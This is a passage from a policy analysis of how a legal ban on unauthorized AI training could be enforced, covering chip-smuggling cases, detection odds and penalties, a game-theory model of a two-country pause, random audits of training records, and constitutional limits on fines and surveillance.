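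Nearly all of the 22% comes from one case, Supermicro. If we count only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that prosecutors traced to China, the share drops to about 5%. Without the case, it would be 0.5%. An average-sized smuggler's chance of being caught was therefore much lower than 22%.

Counting smugglers instead of chips gives another rough figure. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers in China were handling smuggled chips in 2024. If each had a separate supplier abroad, the five American cases in which chips were exported would cover 3% to 13% of the suppliers. Some sellers probably shared suppliers, which would make the true share higher. Most export investigations take years, a lawyer told Gerut, so more charges will also come.

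### The smuggler's profit and his likely punishment

In one order on Epoch AI's list, a broker charged $103 million for about 2,000 chips that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer. Suppose one person kept the $53 million difference and would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison. The table shows his expected penalty when p is 5% and when it is 25%.

| Punishment | Penalty (F) | Expected penalty if p is 5% | Expected penalty if p is 25% |
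| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year in prison | $1 million | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| One year in prison and loss of the profit | $54 million | $2.7 million | $13.5 million |
| A fine of twice the sale price | $206 million | $10.3 million | $51.5 million |
| The same fine and 20 years in prison | $226 million | $11.3 million | $56.5 million |

Only the harshest punishment at the higher p outweighs the profit, and courts may not impose anything close to it. OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that defendants in the Janford case face up to 200 years. But Clough's (2026) *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a man to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. This is only one case, and he may have played a small part. Still,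 p would have to be almost 100% to deter a smuggler who expected that sentence, even if he also lost the profit.

Large fines have gone to established companies. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal shipments of chip technology to China in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials owed $252 million of that for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments. By contrast, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes a prosecutor who described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in that investigation, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

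The Houston case also shows how quickly a government can change what it forbids. On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The Wire China points out that many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

### More investigators

CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export rules. The bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, but much of the recent money went to controls on Russia and a new office for supply chains.

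For fiscal 2027, BIS asked Congress for $450 million, up from $235 million, including money for 290 more enforcement agents (Mondaq, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*). It also wants to raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. The administration is therefore seeking a higher p, the probability of catching violators, although penalties were already severe on paper. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, does not see this as a choice between detection and penalties, and told Congress that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

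Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That is plausible when one case against a company like Applied Materials brings in more than the bureau's yearly budget, but agents who investigated hobbyists would bring in very little.

### A rough p for a training run

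The estimates below give the chance that the authorities discover a training run and punish the person responsible, even if years later. They apply to a violator in a country whose government enforces the ban and can inspect power records. They are judgments based on the evidence above, and the true values could lie outside the ranges.

| Hardware | Rough p | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
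| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents in one place | 50–90% | 1.1–2 |
| 1,000 | 10–50% | 2–10 |
| 100 | 3–25% | 4–33 |
| 16 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| One or two graphics cards at home | 0.01–1% | 100–10,000 |

Satellites, power records, staff and a chip purchase of about $300 million can all expose a violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The row for 100 is based mostly on the smuggling cases, because someone who secretly buys $3 million of chips needs suppliers and helpers much as a small smuggler does. A cluster of 16 takes less money and fewer people but must run for much longer. For the home user, the closest comparisons are Americans who shared music files and Germans who listened to the BBC. Their yearly chance of punishment was somewhere between 1 in 500 and 1 in 8,000. Investigators or neighbors could observe many of them, but a person training a model alone would be harder to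 notice.

The violator from earlier examples owns $200,000 and would gain $50,000. The most he can lose is the equivalent of $1.7 million, so deterring him requires a p of at least 2.9%. The authorities might achieve that for a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, and very probably would for a cluster of 100. For one or two cards at home, even the top of the range for p is too low. At a p of 0.1%, his expected penalty would be at most $1,700.

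More agents would help only if violators were few. If all 290 of the proposed new agents worked on small training runs and each completed two cases a year, they could punish 580 people a year, which is 12% of violators if there are 5,000 but 0.6% if there are 100,000. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would by itself cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, leaving investigators far fewer people to find. He calls the figure speculative, and it applies more to professional researchers than to hobbyists.

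Even if p is high, detection may come too late to stop a training run. The Janford smugglers made their last successful delivery in January 2025, and prosecutors announced charges ten months later. In ten months, a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could complete two runs of 10^24 FLOP each and half of a third.

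## Models of an AI ban: deterring violators and preventing violations

Interdiction, unlike punishment, has to happen by a deadline. The economist Li Gan includes such a deadline in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development.

### Two countries that agree to pause

In Gan's model, one country leads in AI and the other is six months behind. Each decides whether to honor the pause or secretly keep making its AI more capable. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4, and the two share control equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2 and advancing lowers it by 0.8.

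| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cheats and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although they would have gotten 2.5 each if both had paused.

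Monitoring changes this because a country that learns of cheating in time restarts its own program, which leaves the cheat with the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because racing is better for that country than the 0.6 it would get by standing still. Suppose inspectors uncover a secret program at an average rate of m findings per month, and a response would still help for w months, a period Gan calls the response window. The chance of a finding within the window is then 1 − e^(−mw).

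If q is the chance of detection in time, cheating does not pay when:

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

The smallest q that satisfies this is 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%. With a 12-month window, inspectors need a detection rate of only 0.032 per month, which means a secret program would run for an average of 31 months before they found it. Monitoring at this level deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of catching up with the paused leader before the leader reacts.

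### Why the agreement runs out of time

Although the follower is only six months behind, it starts with a 12-month window because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and slows down.

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more hardware and catches up faster. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

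Inspectors then have to work faster to keep the chance of timely detection at 32%. Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each country 27 × m, and pausing is worth only 1.5 more to it than racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9 the window is shorter than that, so the countries can no longer sustain the agreement, even though the visible gap between them has not changed.

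The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement would never hold at the baseline monitoring cost. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and has no evidence for the values assigned to survival and control. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from letting hardware accumulate during a ban. A treaty that also limited chip production should last longer.

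Gan also tries much higher risks, taken from a simulation in which a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather stay paused than restart, because racing would probably destroy both countries. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. A severe penalty can therefore deter less than a moderate one if it also harms the punisher.

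### Harsher penalties for a cheating state

The only penalty in Gan's model is a resumed race. Gan does not vary it, but the same equation can be solved for any payoff P that a cheat receives after detection. P might be far below 1.0 if other countries imposed sanctions or, as Barnett suggests for extreme cases, used military force. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating becomes:

q = (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − P)

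The table assumes a 12-month window and Gan's monitoring cost.

| Payoff after detection (P) | Detection needed | Monitoring cost to each country | Chance that a cheat succeeds anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the race resumes) | 32% | 0.86 | 68% |
| 0 | 22% | 0.56 | 78% |
| −10 | 5% | 0.12 | 95% |
| −100 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 99% |

As in Becker's result, here applied to states, a harsh enough penalty replaces most of the monitoring. It also makes the agreement last longer. At P = −10, the window could shrink to about one month before deterrence cost more than the countries would pay. But less monitoring also means fewer chances to stop someone who cheats anyway.

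A government might cheat because it has found a way around half the inspections. Cheating would then be worthwhile at the monitoring levels in the table, whether P was 1 or −10. It would succeed 83% of the time under the milder penalty and 97% under the harsher one.

The countries could keep the harsh penalty and still monitor as much as they are willing to pay for, which is 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, a breakout that takes 12 months still succeeds about 51% of the time, whatever the value of P. Reducing that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing. The countries would therefore pay for deterrence, but they would pay for reliable interdiction only if monitoring became about 70% cheaper.

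A severe penalty also has to be believable. Barnett worries that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, though he thinks leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI programs would probably follow through.

Another way to deter cheating is to make it less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has a simpler model in which an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds least to a country's chance of winning the race. The paper favors agreements based on verification, partly because they make it harder for a defector to build a large lead. In Gan's example, if the payoff from successful cheating fell from 3.2 to 2.8, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 32% to 17% with no change in the penalty.

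### From two states to a million people

A ban on home training has to restrain far more than two parties. Suppose N people could each complete a forbidden run, each tries with probability v in a given year, and the authorities stop a share i of the attempts in time. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one completed run is approximately:

1 − e^(−N × v × (1 − i))

With a million capable people and a one-in-a-million chance that each tries, the chance is 63%. Stopping half the attempts lowers it to 39%.

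| Attempts stopped in time | At least one completed run in a year | In ten years | Median wait for the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% | nearly 100% | 8 months |
| 50% | 39% | 99% | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 10% | 63% | 7 years |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 69 years |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies similar reasoning to engineered diseases. Even with optimistic assumptions about human psychology, its model gives civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) works out a specific case. About 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilization, the median time until one did would be 3.8 years. If the project cost $1 billion, only 2,755 people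 and families could afford it, and the median would be 251 years. Cheaper AI training would likewise increase N and shorten the time until someone violated a ban, even if nobody became more inclined to break the law.

Penalties work by lowering v. Suppose that 20 of the million people would complete the forbidden kind of training run this year if it were legal, and that harsh penalties deter all but one of them on average. The law prevents 95% of the runs, which would be a great success for most criminal laws, but the chance of at least one run only drops from nearly 100% to 63%.

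These figures are probably too high for a single year because they assume that attempts are independent. If attempts cluster, for instance after someone publishes an easy method, more years will have no runs, even if the average number of runs per year is the same. This error matters much less than the uncertainty in v, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

### People whom no penalty deters

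In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that physics allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would do it, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls those who would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million.

Bostrom argues that if a technology is sufficiently destructive, people who do not mind losing everything make deterrence inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught". In Becker's terms, neither the probability of punishment (p) nor its severity (F) matters to them. A state would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who started preparing an attack. Bostrom pictures everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behavior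 and alerts human officers. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world economic output. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger of tyranny.

He also doubts that shrinking the residual number of attackers would help much. He estimates that halving it would lower the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because we do not know whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. Halving helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving makes a difference in 5–10% of cases.

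The argument only partly fits AI training. Most people who would train a forbidden model want money or recognition, or think the government exaggerates the danger. They do not want to destroy anything, and they usually mind going to prison. Under a training ban, the people who cannot be deterred would probably also include those who are sure they will not be caught, and perhaps some who expect the finished model to make them too powerful to punish.

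### How far the argument reaches

Bostrom accepts that at first, perhaps for several years, only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use a dangerous technology, and that screening them could noticeably reduce the risk. If 10,000 people rather than a million could complete a forbidden run, and each still had a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year, the yearly risk would be 1% instead of 63%. But people who acquire a rare skill may be unusually eager to use it. If one in 10,000 of them tried each year, the risk would again be 63%.

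A single violation may also fall well short of catastrophe. Bostrom compares a bomb that takes a semi-skilled team of five a year to build with a germ that takes the same effort. The bombs might leave most cities standing, while one release of the germ could kill billions. We don't know where forbidden AI models fall between these cases. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) thinks many disputes about catastrophic risk come down to whether simple, cheap "recipes for ruin" exist at all. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such technologies are extremely unlikely to turn up. He adds that the answer depends partly on circumstances, such as whether people already have immunity to a germ that could otherwise start a pandemic.

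If each completed run has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, deterrence looks much better. With 20 runs a year, the yearly risk is 18%. Penalties that cut the number to one run a year lower the risk to 1%. The case for stopping every run therefore depends on the belief that a single run is likely to cause a catastrophe.

Even a ban that eventually fails can leave time to build defenses. In the table above, stopping 90% of attempts raises the median time to the first completed run from 8 months to about 7 years. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. This assumes that the first country to finish developing advanced AI also ends the danger from the other. If the danger continues until both have finished, even a 24-month pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%. Delay therefore helps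 more if the defense also protects against whoever finishes later.

Policy may itself affect how many people are undeterrable. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about what makes people want to destroy civilization. He proposes that totalitarian repression and ideology radicalize many of them, and warns that more surveillance and policing could radicalize more, even if governments mean well. His main illustration is fictional, the scientist Ye Wenjie in the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of this effect is unknown. If the effect is real, it would probably apply to 30-year sentences for training a model as well as to cameras in homes.

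### Random audits of training records

A government could also check a random sample of what registered computers do. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a method for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further on new data) and want to know whether the provider did the work as agreed.

During training, the provider records each step and regularly saves the complete state of the run. It then seals the records with a cryptographic code that would reveal any later change. The auditor randomly chooses which steps to check only after the records are sealed. For each chosen step, the auditor restores the last state saved before it, repeats the computation and compares the results. Because the provider does not know the choice in advance, it cannot limit falsification to the steps that will go unchecked.

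If N is the number of steps, k the number of false ones and s the number the auditor checks, the chance of selecting at least one false step is:

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. With 10 checks in a 200-step run, the chance of finding at least one false step is 5% if the provider falsified one step, 23% if it falsified five, 41% if it falsified ten and 90% if it falsified 40. If it falsified only one step, a 90% chance of finding it would take 180 checks. Random audits are therefore much better at finding large deviations than small ones.

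In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues planted three violations in a 100-step training run and drew ten steps at random to check. The auditor's program accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the provider had reported a false figure. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Making the computation exactly repeatable accounted for nearly all of the 13–50% that the system added to training time for models of this size.

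Aiming checks at steps with unusual measurements sometimes helped. To have a 90% chance of detecting an altered setting in five steps of a 200-step run, the auditor needed 19 aimed checks, compared with 74 random ones. For skipped steps, aiming worked worse than random choice in two runs out of three, because the skipped steps did not look unusual.

For a training ban, regulators could require data centers to seal their records every week instead of at the end. If each weekly audit had a 5% chance of exposing a forbidden run, a two-year run would have a 93% chance of being discovered within the first year and about a 0.5% chance of finishing undetected. Modest checks can therefore interrupt long runs, but a one-week run would escape 95% of the time. Regulators would still need an enforceable penalty to deter these short runs, though they could set it at 20 times the gain instead of thousands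 of times.

The method covers only computation that the provider declares. A successful audit confirms that the checked steps match the records, but does not show the provider's total computing. A provider could keep accurate records of a permitted run while training a forbidden model on other chips, so inspectors would also have to account for all the hardware. The auditor needs access to the training data, the model, and matching hardware and software. Random audits could lower the cost of monitoring registered clusters, but someone training in secret at home would have no sealed records to check.

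## Legal limits and political costs of harsh penalties and of monitoring

With weekly audits, deterring violations at a data center might take a penalty, F, of 20 times the violator's gain, which courts could probably accept. Deterring home training would take a penalty of 1,000 times the gain if the chance of detection, p, is 0.1%. Courts in the United States and Europe can strike down a punishment that is far out of proportion to the offense, so a legislature may be unable to set F that high.

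### How large a fine can be

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that a fine is excessive if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. The case concerned Hosep Bajakajian, who had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The government wanted to keep all of it. The Court refused because the money was lawful, the offense was a failure to report, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

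In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines also binds the states. Tyson Timbs had sold a small amount of heroin to undercover police, and Indiana seized the Land Rover he had bought for $42,000 with his father's life insurance money. The car had cost more than four times the maximum fine for his offense, which was $10,000. The Court left it to Indiana's courts to decide whether the seizure was excessive, and they ordered the state to return the car.

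Neither case sets a maximum ratio. But if courts allowed fines of up to k times the gain, fines alone would deter only if p were at least 1/k. With a limit of 10 times the gain, p would have to be at least 10%, far above any plausible value for one or two graphics cards at home.

A legislature could answer that the seriousness of the offense depends on the danger, not on the violator's gain. If a training run might kill people, a $50 million fine for a $50,000 gain may be proportionate, and American courts usually defer to legislatures on such judgments. This argument is much stronger for a run of 10^27 FLOP than for a student's small run that became illegal when the limit was lowered.

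American courts rarely object to the length of a prison sentence. In 2003, the Supreme Court upheld 25 years to life for a man with earlier convictions who had stolen three golf clubs. A US government that wanted an extreme penalty F would therefore be freer to use prison than fines, although prison costs society more. Fines can also be slow to collect, as the ruling on the radio regulator's penalties showed.

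Article 49(3) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids penalties that are disproportionate to the offense. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The AI Act also requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". In 2019, the EU's top court rejected Austrian rules that had led to fines of millions of euros over missing payroll documents and work permits. The court relied on companies' freedom to provide services rather than on the Charter, but it objected to fines that multiplied with each worker and had no upper limit.

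### Ordering a model deleted

A court could also order a violator to destroy the model. This would remove the violator's gain and, if no copies survive, the danger. The US Federal Trade Commission first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The commission's orders cover any model that came "in whole or in part" from unlawful data.

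Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, argues that requiring a company to delete a model trained on illegally used data can be grossly disproportionate. Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the text that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. If using them had been illegal, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy the entire model. A 500-word blog post would have the same effect, so anyone with a small claim could threaten a company's main asset and demand a large settlement.

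Wilf-Townsend accepts that a low chance of detection can justify a penalty greater than the harm. But the penalty must still bear some relation to the harm, and the value of a deleted model may not. He thinks courts should ask how much of the model's value came from the violation, how blameworthy the developer was, who would suffer from the deletion, and whether a milder remedy would work.

His argument concerns unlawful data rather than unlicensed training. A model trained entirely in secret owes all its value to the violation, so deleting it would easily pass his first test. Deletion would be harder to justify if a company exceeded its permitted FLOP by 1% because of a counting error. If someone illegally trained a lawful model further, a court could order only the new version deleted.

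### Choosing whom to punish

The legal scholar William Stuntz argued in a 2001 article, *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, that legislators and prosecutors both gain from broad criminal laws with harsh sentences. Legislators gain because voters see them acting against crime, and they can trust prosecutors to ignore most minor violations. Prosecutors gain because broad offenses are easier to prove and the threat of a long sentence persuades defendants to plead guilty. These laws shift the decision about who goes to prison from legislators to prosecutors.

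Suppose 100,000 people break a training ban each year and the government prosecutes 100 of them. The average probability of prosecution, p, is 0.1%. But if officials already know that a certain critic trains models at home, p for that person might be 90%. If the penalty, F, is $50 million, most violators face an expected penalty of $50,000, while the critic faces one of $45 million.

Russia used its software piracy laws against critics of the government. In January 2010, police raided Baikal Environmental Wave, a group in Irkutsk that was planning protests against Vladimir Putin's decision to reopen a polluting paper factory. They took 12 computers, saying they were looking for pirated Microsoft programs. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Using Microsoft, Kremlin suppresses dissent*, a reprint of a 2010 New York Times report, the authorities had carried out dozens of similar raids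 on advocacy groups and opposition newspapers. They rarely if ever raided groups that supported the government, although piracy was rampant in Russia.

The environmentalists said they had bought legal software to deny the police an excuse, and they showed the officers their receipts. The police still kept the computers until July and questioned some of the group's supporters. Broadband Breakfast reported that the authorities dropped the case after Microsoft declined to cooperate, but by then they had copied the group's files and disrupted its work without a conviction.

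American law offers only weak protection against selective prosecution. In the early 1980s, about 674,000 young men had failed to register for a possible military draft, a crime that carried up to five years in prison. At first, the government prosecuted only men who had announced their refusal or had been reported by others. David Wayte, who had written to officials to say he would not register, argued that the government was punishing him for speaking out. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1985, partly because he had not shown that prosecutors chose him for his protest.

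A ban on unauthorized AI training could protect a government in the same way if its opponents wanted to build their own models. It could also protect licensed companies, which would have lawyers, contacts with the regulator and good reason to report unlicensed rivals. A government that depended on those companies for its own AI might overlook their violations while prosecuting a startup for a smaller one. No country has such a ban yet, so these predictions are based on how other laws have worked.

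Milder penalties would reduce what officials could threaten, but they would not remove the danger, since the Russian police did most of their damage by seizing computers. If officials published the order in which they would pursue cases, such as largest training runs first or owners chosen by public lottery, favoritism would be easier to spot.

### What inspectors may look at

Monitoring everyone leaves officials less choice about whom to check, but it raises privacy objections. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examines what the US government could require of companies that rent out computing power. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. A company can usually examine its customers' data for its own business reasons, but if the law forces it to search, courts may treat it as an agent of the government.

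Lu distinguishes records of computing use from customers' data. Customers have little claim to privacy in how much computing they bought and when, because the seller keeps those records to run its business. By contrast, several courts and scholars compare encrypted training data to the contents of a locked container, although the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption resembles writing in a foreign language, which does not create a right to privacy.

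The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company disclose. Lu thinks a duty to report plain facts, such as the length of a training run, would probably be constitutional. A duty to judge whether a model could be used maliciously is more doubtful, and forcing a company to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional compelled speech. A FLOP limit has an advantage here because checking it starts with the kind of factual records that Lu thinks the government can demand.

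A later decision strengthened the protection of data that people store with companies. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained from Google the locations of phones near a robbed credit union in Virginia. This was a search even though the data covered a short period and the phones' owners had let Google collect it. The Court contrasted location records with phone numbers and bank records, which reveal less. A bill for computing time is closer to a bank record, so Lu's distinction probably survives. But NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the decision casts serious doubt on the broader rule that people lose their privacy in digital information by sharing it with a company.

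Homes have the strongest legal protection against searches. In 2001, the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect heat from marijuana lamps. Police would presumably also need a warrant to look for heat from graphics cards. A legislature might try to authorize random visits, since the Court has allowed housing inspectors to get warrants for a whole area without suspecting any particular home. But courts might not extend that rule to computers, because a computer's files reveal much more about someone than a home's wiring does.

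The law may also bar the use of electricity records for monitoring. For about a decade, Sacramento's public power company searched customers' smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing and sent police more than 33,000 tips, according to EFF. A judge ended the program in 2025 under a California law that protects electricity data. Techdirt's *Victory! Court Ends Dragnet Electricity Surveillance Program In Sacramento* explains that the court did not consider the program an investigation because it treated all 650,000 customers as suspects instead of focusing on particular crimes and suspects.

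Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the utility's threshold for suspicion was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 and later fell. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents running continuously uses about 11,700 kilowatt-hours a month, so the program would have flagged one in a house. One or two graphics cards would use about 700 at most. The ruling rests on a state law that legislators could change. But where such laws apply, p for a small cluster is lower than the earlier estimates, which assumed the government could inspect power records.

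The program also made selective enforcement possible. EFF alleged that an analyst left out homes in a mostly white neighborhood, and that a police official removed names that did not sound Asian from a list before passing it on.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Sacramento's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high electricity use. When violators are rare, even a much more accurate test would flag mostly innocent people.

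Suppose a program monitors 100 million devices, and 100 of them belong to violators. It flags 90% of the violators' devices and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Let N be the number of devices, V the number of violators, d the detection rate and a the rate of false alarms. The chance that a flagged device belongs to a violator is:

(V × d) / (V × d + (N − V) × a) = 90 / (90 + 100,000)

About one in 1,100 flagged devices would belong to a violator. At $1,000 a visit, checking every flagged device would cost about $100 million, or $1.1 million for each violator found. For half the alarms to be real, the program could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1.1 million innocent devices.

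A second test of the same accuracy would help a lot if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, leaving only 81 violators and about 100 innocent people flagged by both. But whatever made an innocent owner look guilty the first time, such as rendering animated films all night, might well cause the same error in the second test.

Most false alarms should end with a visit and an apology. But suppose courts convict every violator the program flags, along with one in 1,000 of the innocent people whose devices it flags. The table compares three policies that each deter a run worth $50,000.

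| Policy | Violators convicted | Innocent people convicted | Penalty for each | Total loss to the innocent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor every device, mild penalty | 90 | 100 | $55,556 | $5.6 million |
| Monitor a random 1%, harsh penalty | about 1 | 1 | $5.56 million | $5.6 million |
| Monitor every device, harsh penalty | 90 | 100 | $5.56 million | $556 million |

If the government checks fewer devices and raises the penalty to compensate, the total wrongful punishment stays the same, but it falls on one person instead of 100. That person is probably ruined, and if the penalty includes 30 years in prison, the government can't give the years back when it discovers the mistake. Combining full monitoring with the harsh penalty makes the total wrongful punishment 100 times as large, although the mild penalty was already enough to deter this violator.

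Fear of a mistake would also affect people who are never charged. A student who could face a ruinous penalty over a wrong FLOP count might give up lawful research or avoid buying a powerful graphics card.

### Must a lasting ban end in total surveillance?

Critics of a long ban argue that it would eventually have to cover ordinary computers, because chips and training methods keep improving. Bostrom's proposal to put cameras and microphones on everyone is an extreme example of where this reasoning can lead.

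Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their proposed treaty, such as central control of chips and tracking of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence could hold unrivaled power, perhaps with only one to ten people in charge. They would limit the risk of abuse through international control, narrow powers and public reporting. They also oppose monitoring home computers, so their plan depends on its restrictions on research.

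Other defenders of a ban would also halt progress in chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1,000 times as much compute as a home user can assemble. Better training methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, and home hardware doubles in speed every two years. The number of years until a home user can train the model is ln(1,000) divided by the sum of the two annual growth rates, ln(3) and ln(2)/2.

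| What the government restricts | Time until home hardware is enough |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 years |
| Chip progress, completely | 6 years |
| Training research, completely | 20 years |
| Both, to a tenth of their usual speed | 48 years |

Stopping chip progress gains little unless research slows too. Even the 48 years could shrink, since one advance as large as the transformer would cut it by about 14 years.

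Defenders say governments could use those decades to develop chips that run only approved code while keeping the owner's data private. iPhones and game consoles already run only code that carries an approved digital signature. If only powerful AI chips had to work this way, most people might hardly notice. But whoever approves the code would control what many people can do with their own machines, and companies also use these chips for graphics and scientific computing.

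People disagree most about whether governments can slow the research. Supporters of a ban expect progress to slow sharply once large companies can no longer invest in it, especially if the work becomes as socially unacceptable as designing nuclear weapons at home. Skeptics note that researchers developed many recent methods on small clusters, and that a much more efficient approach might come from a few people working on theory. Physicists can still publish basic research on lasers, even though some of it might one day make uranium enrichment cheaper.

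A research ban would reduce the privacy problem but create a free speech problem. In 1979, a US judge temporarily stopped The Progressive magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Papers on efficient training would be harder to suppress, because many more people can understand and use them.
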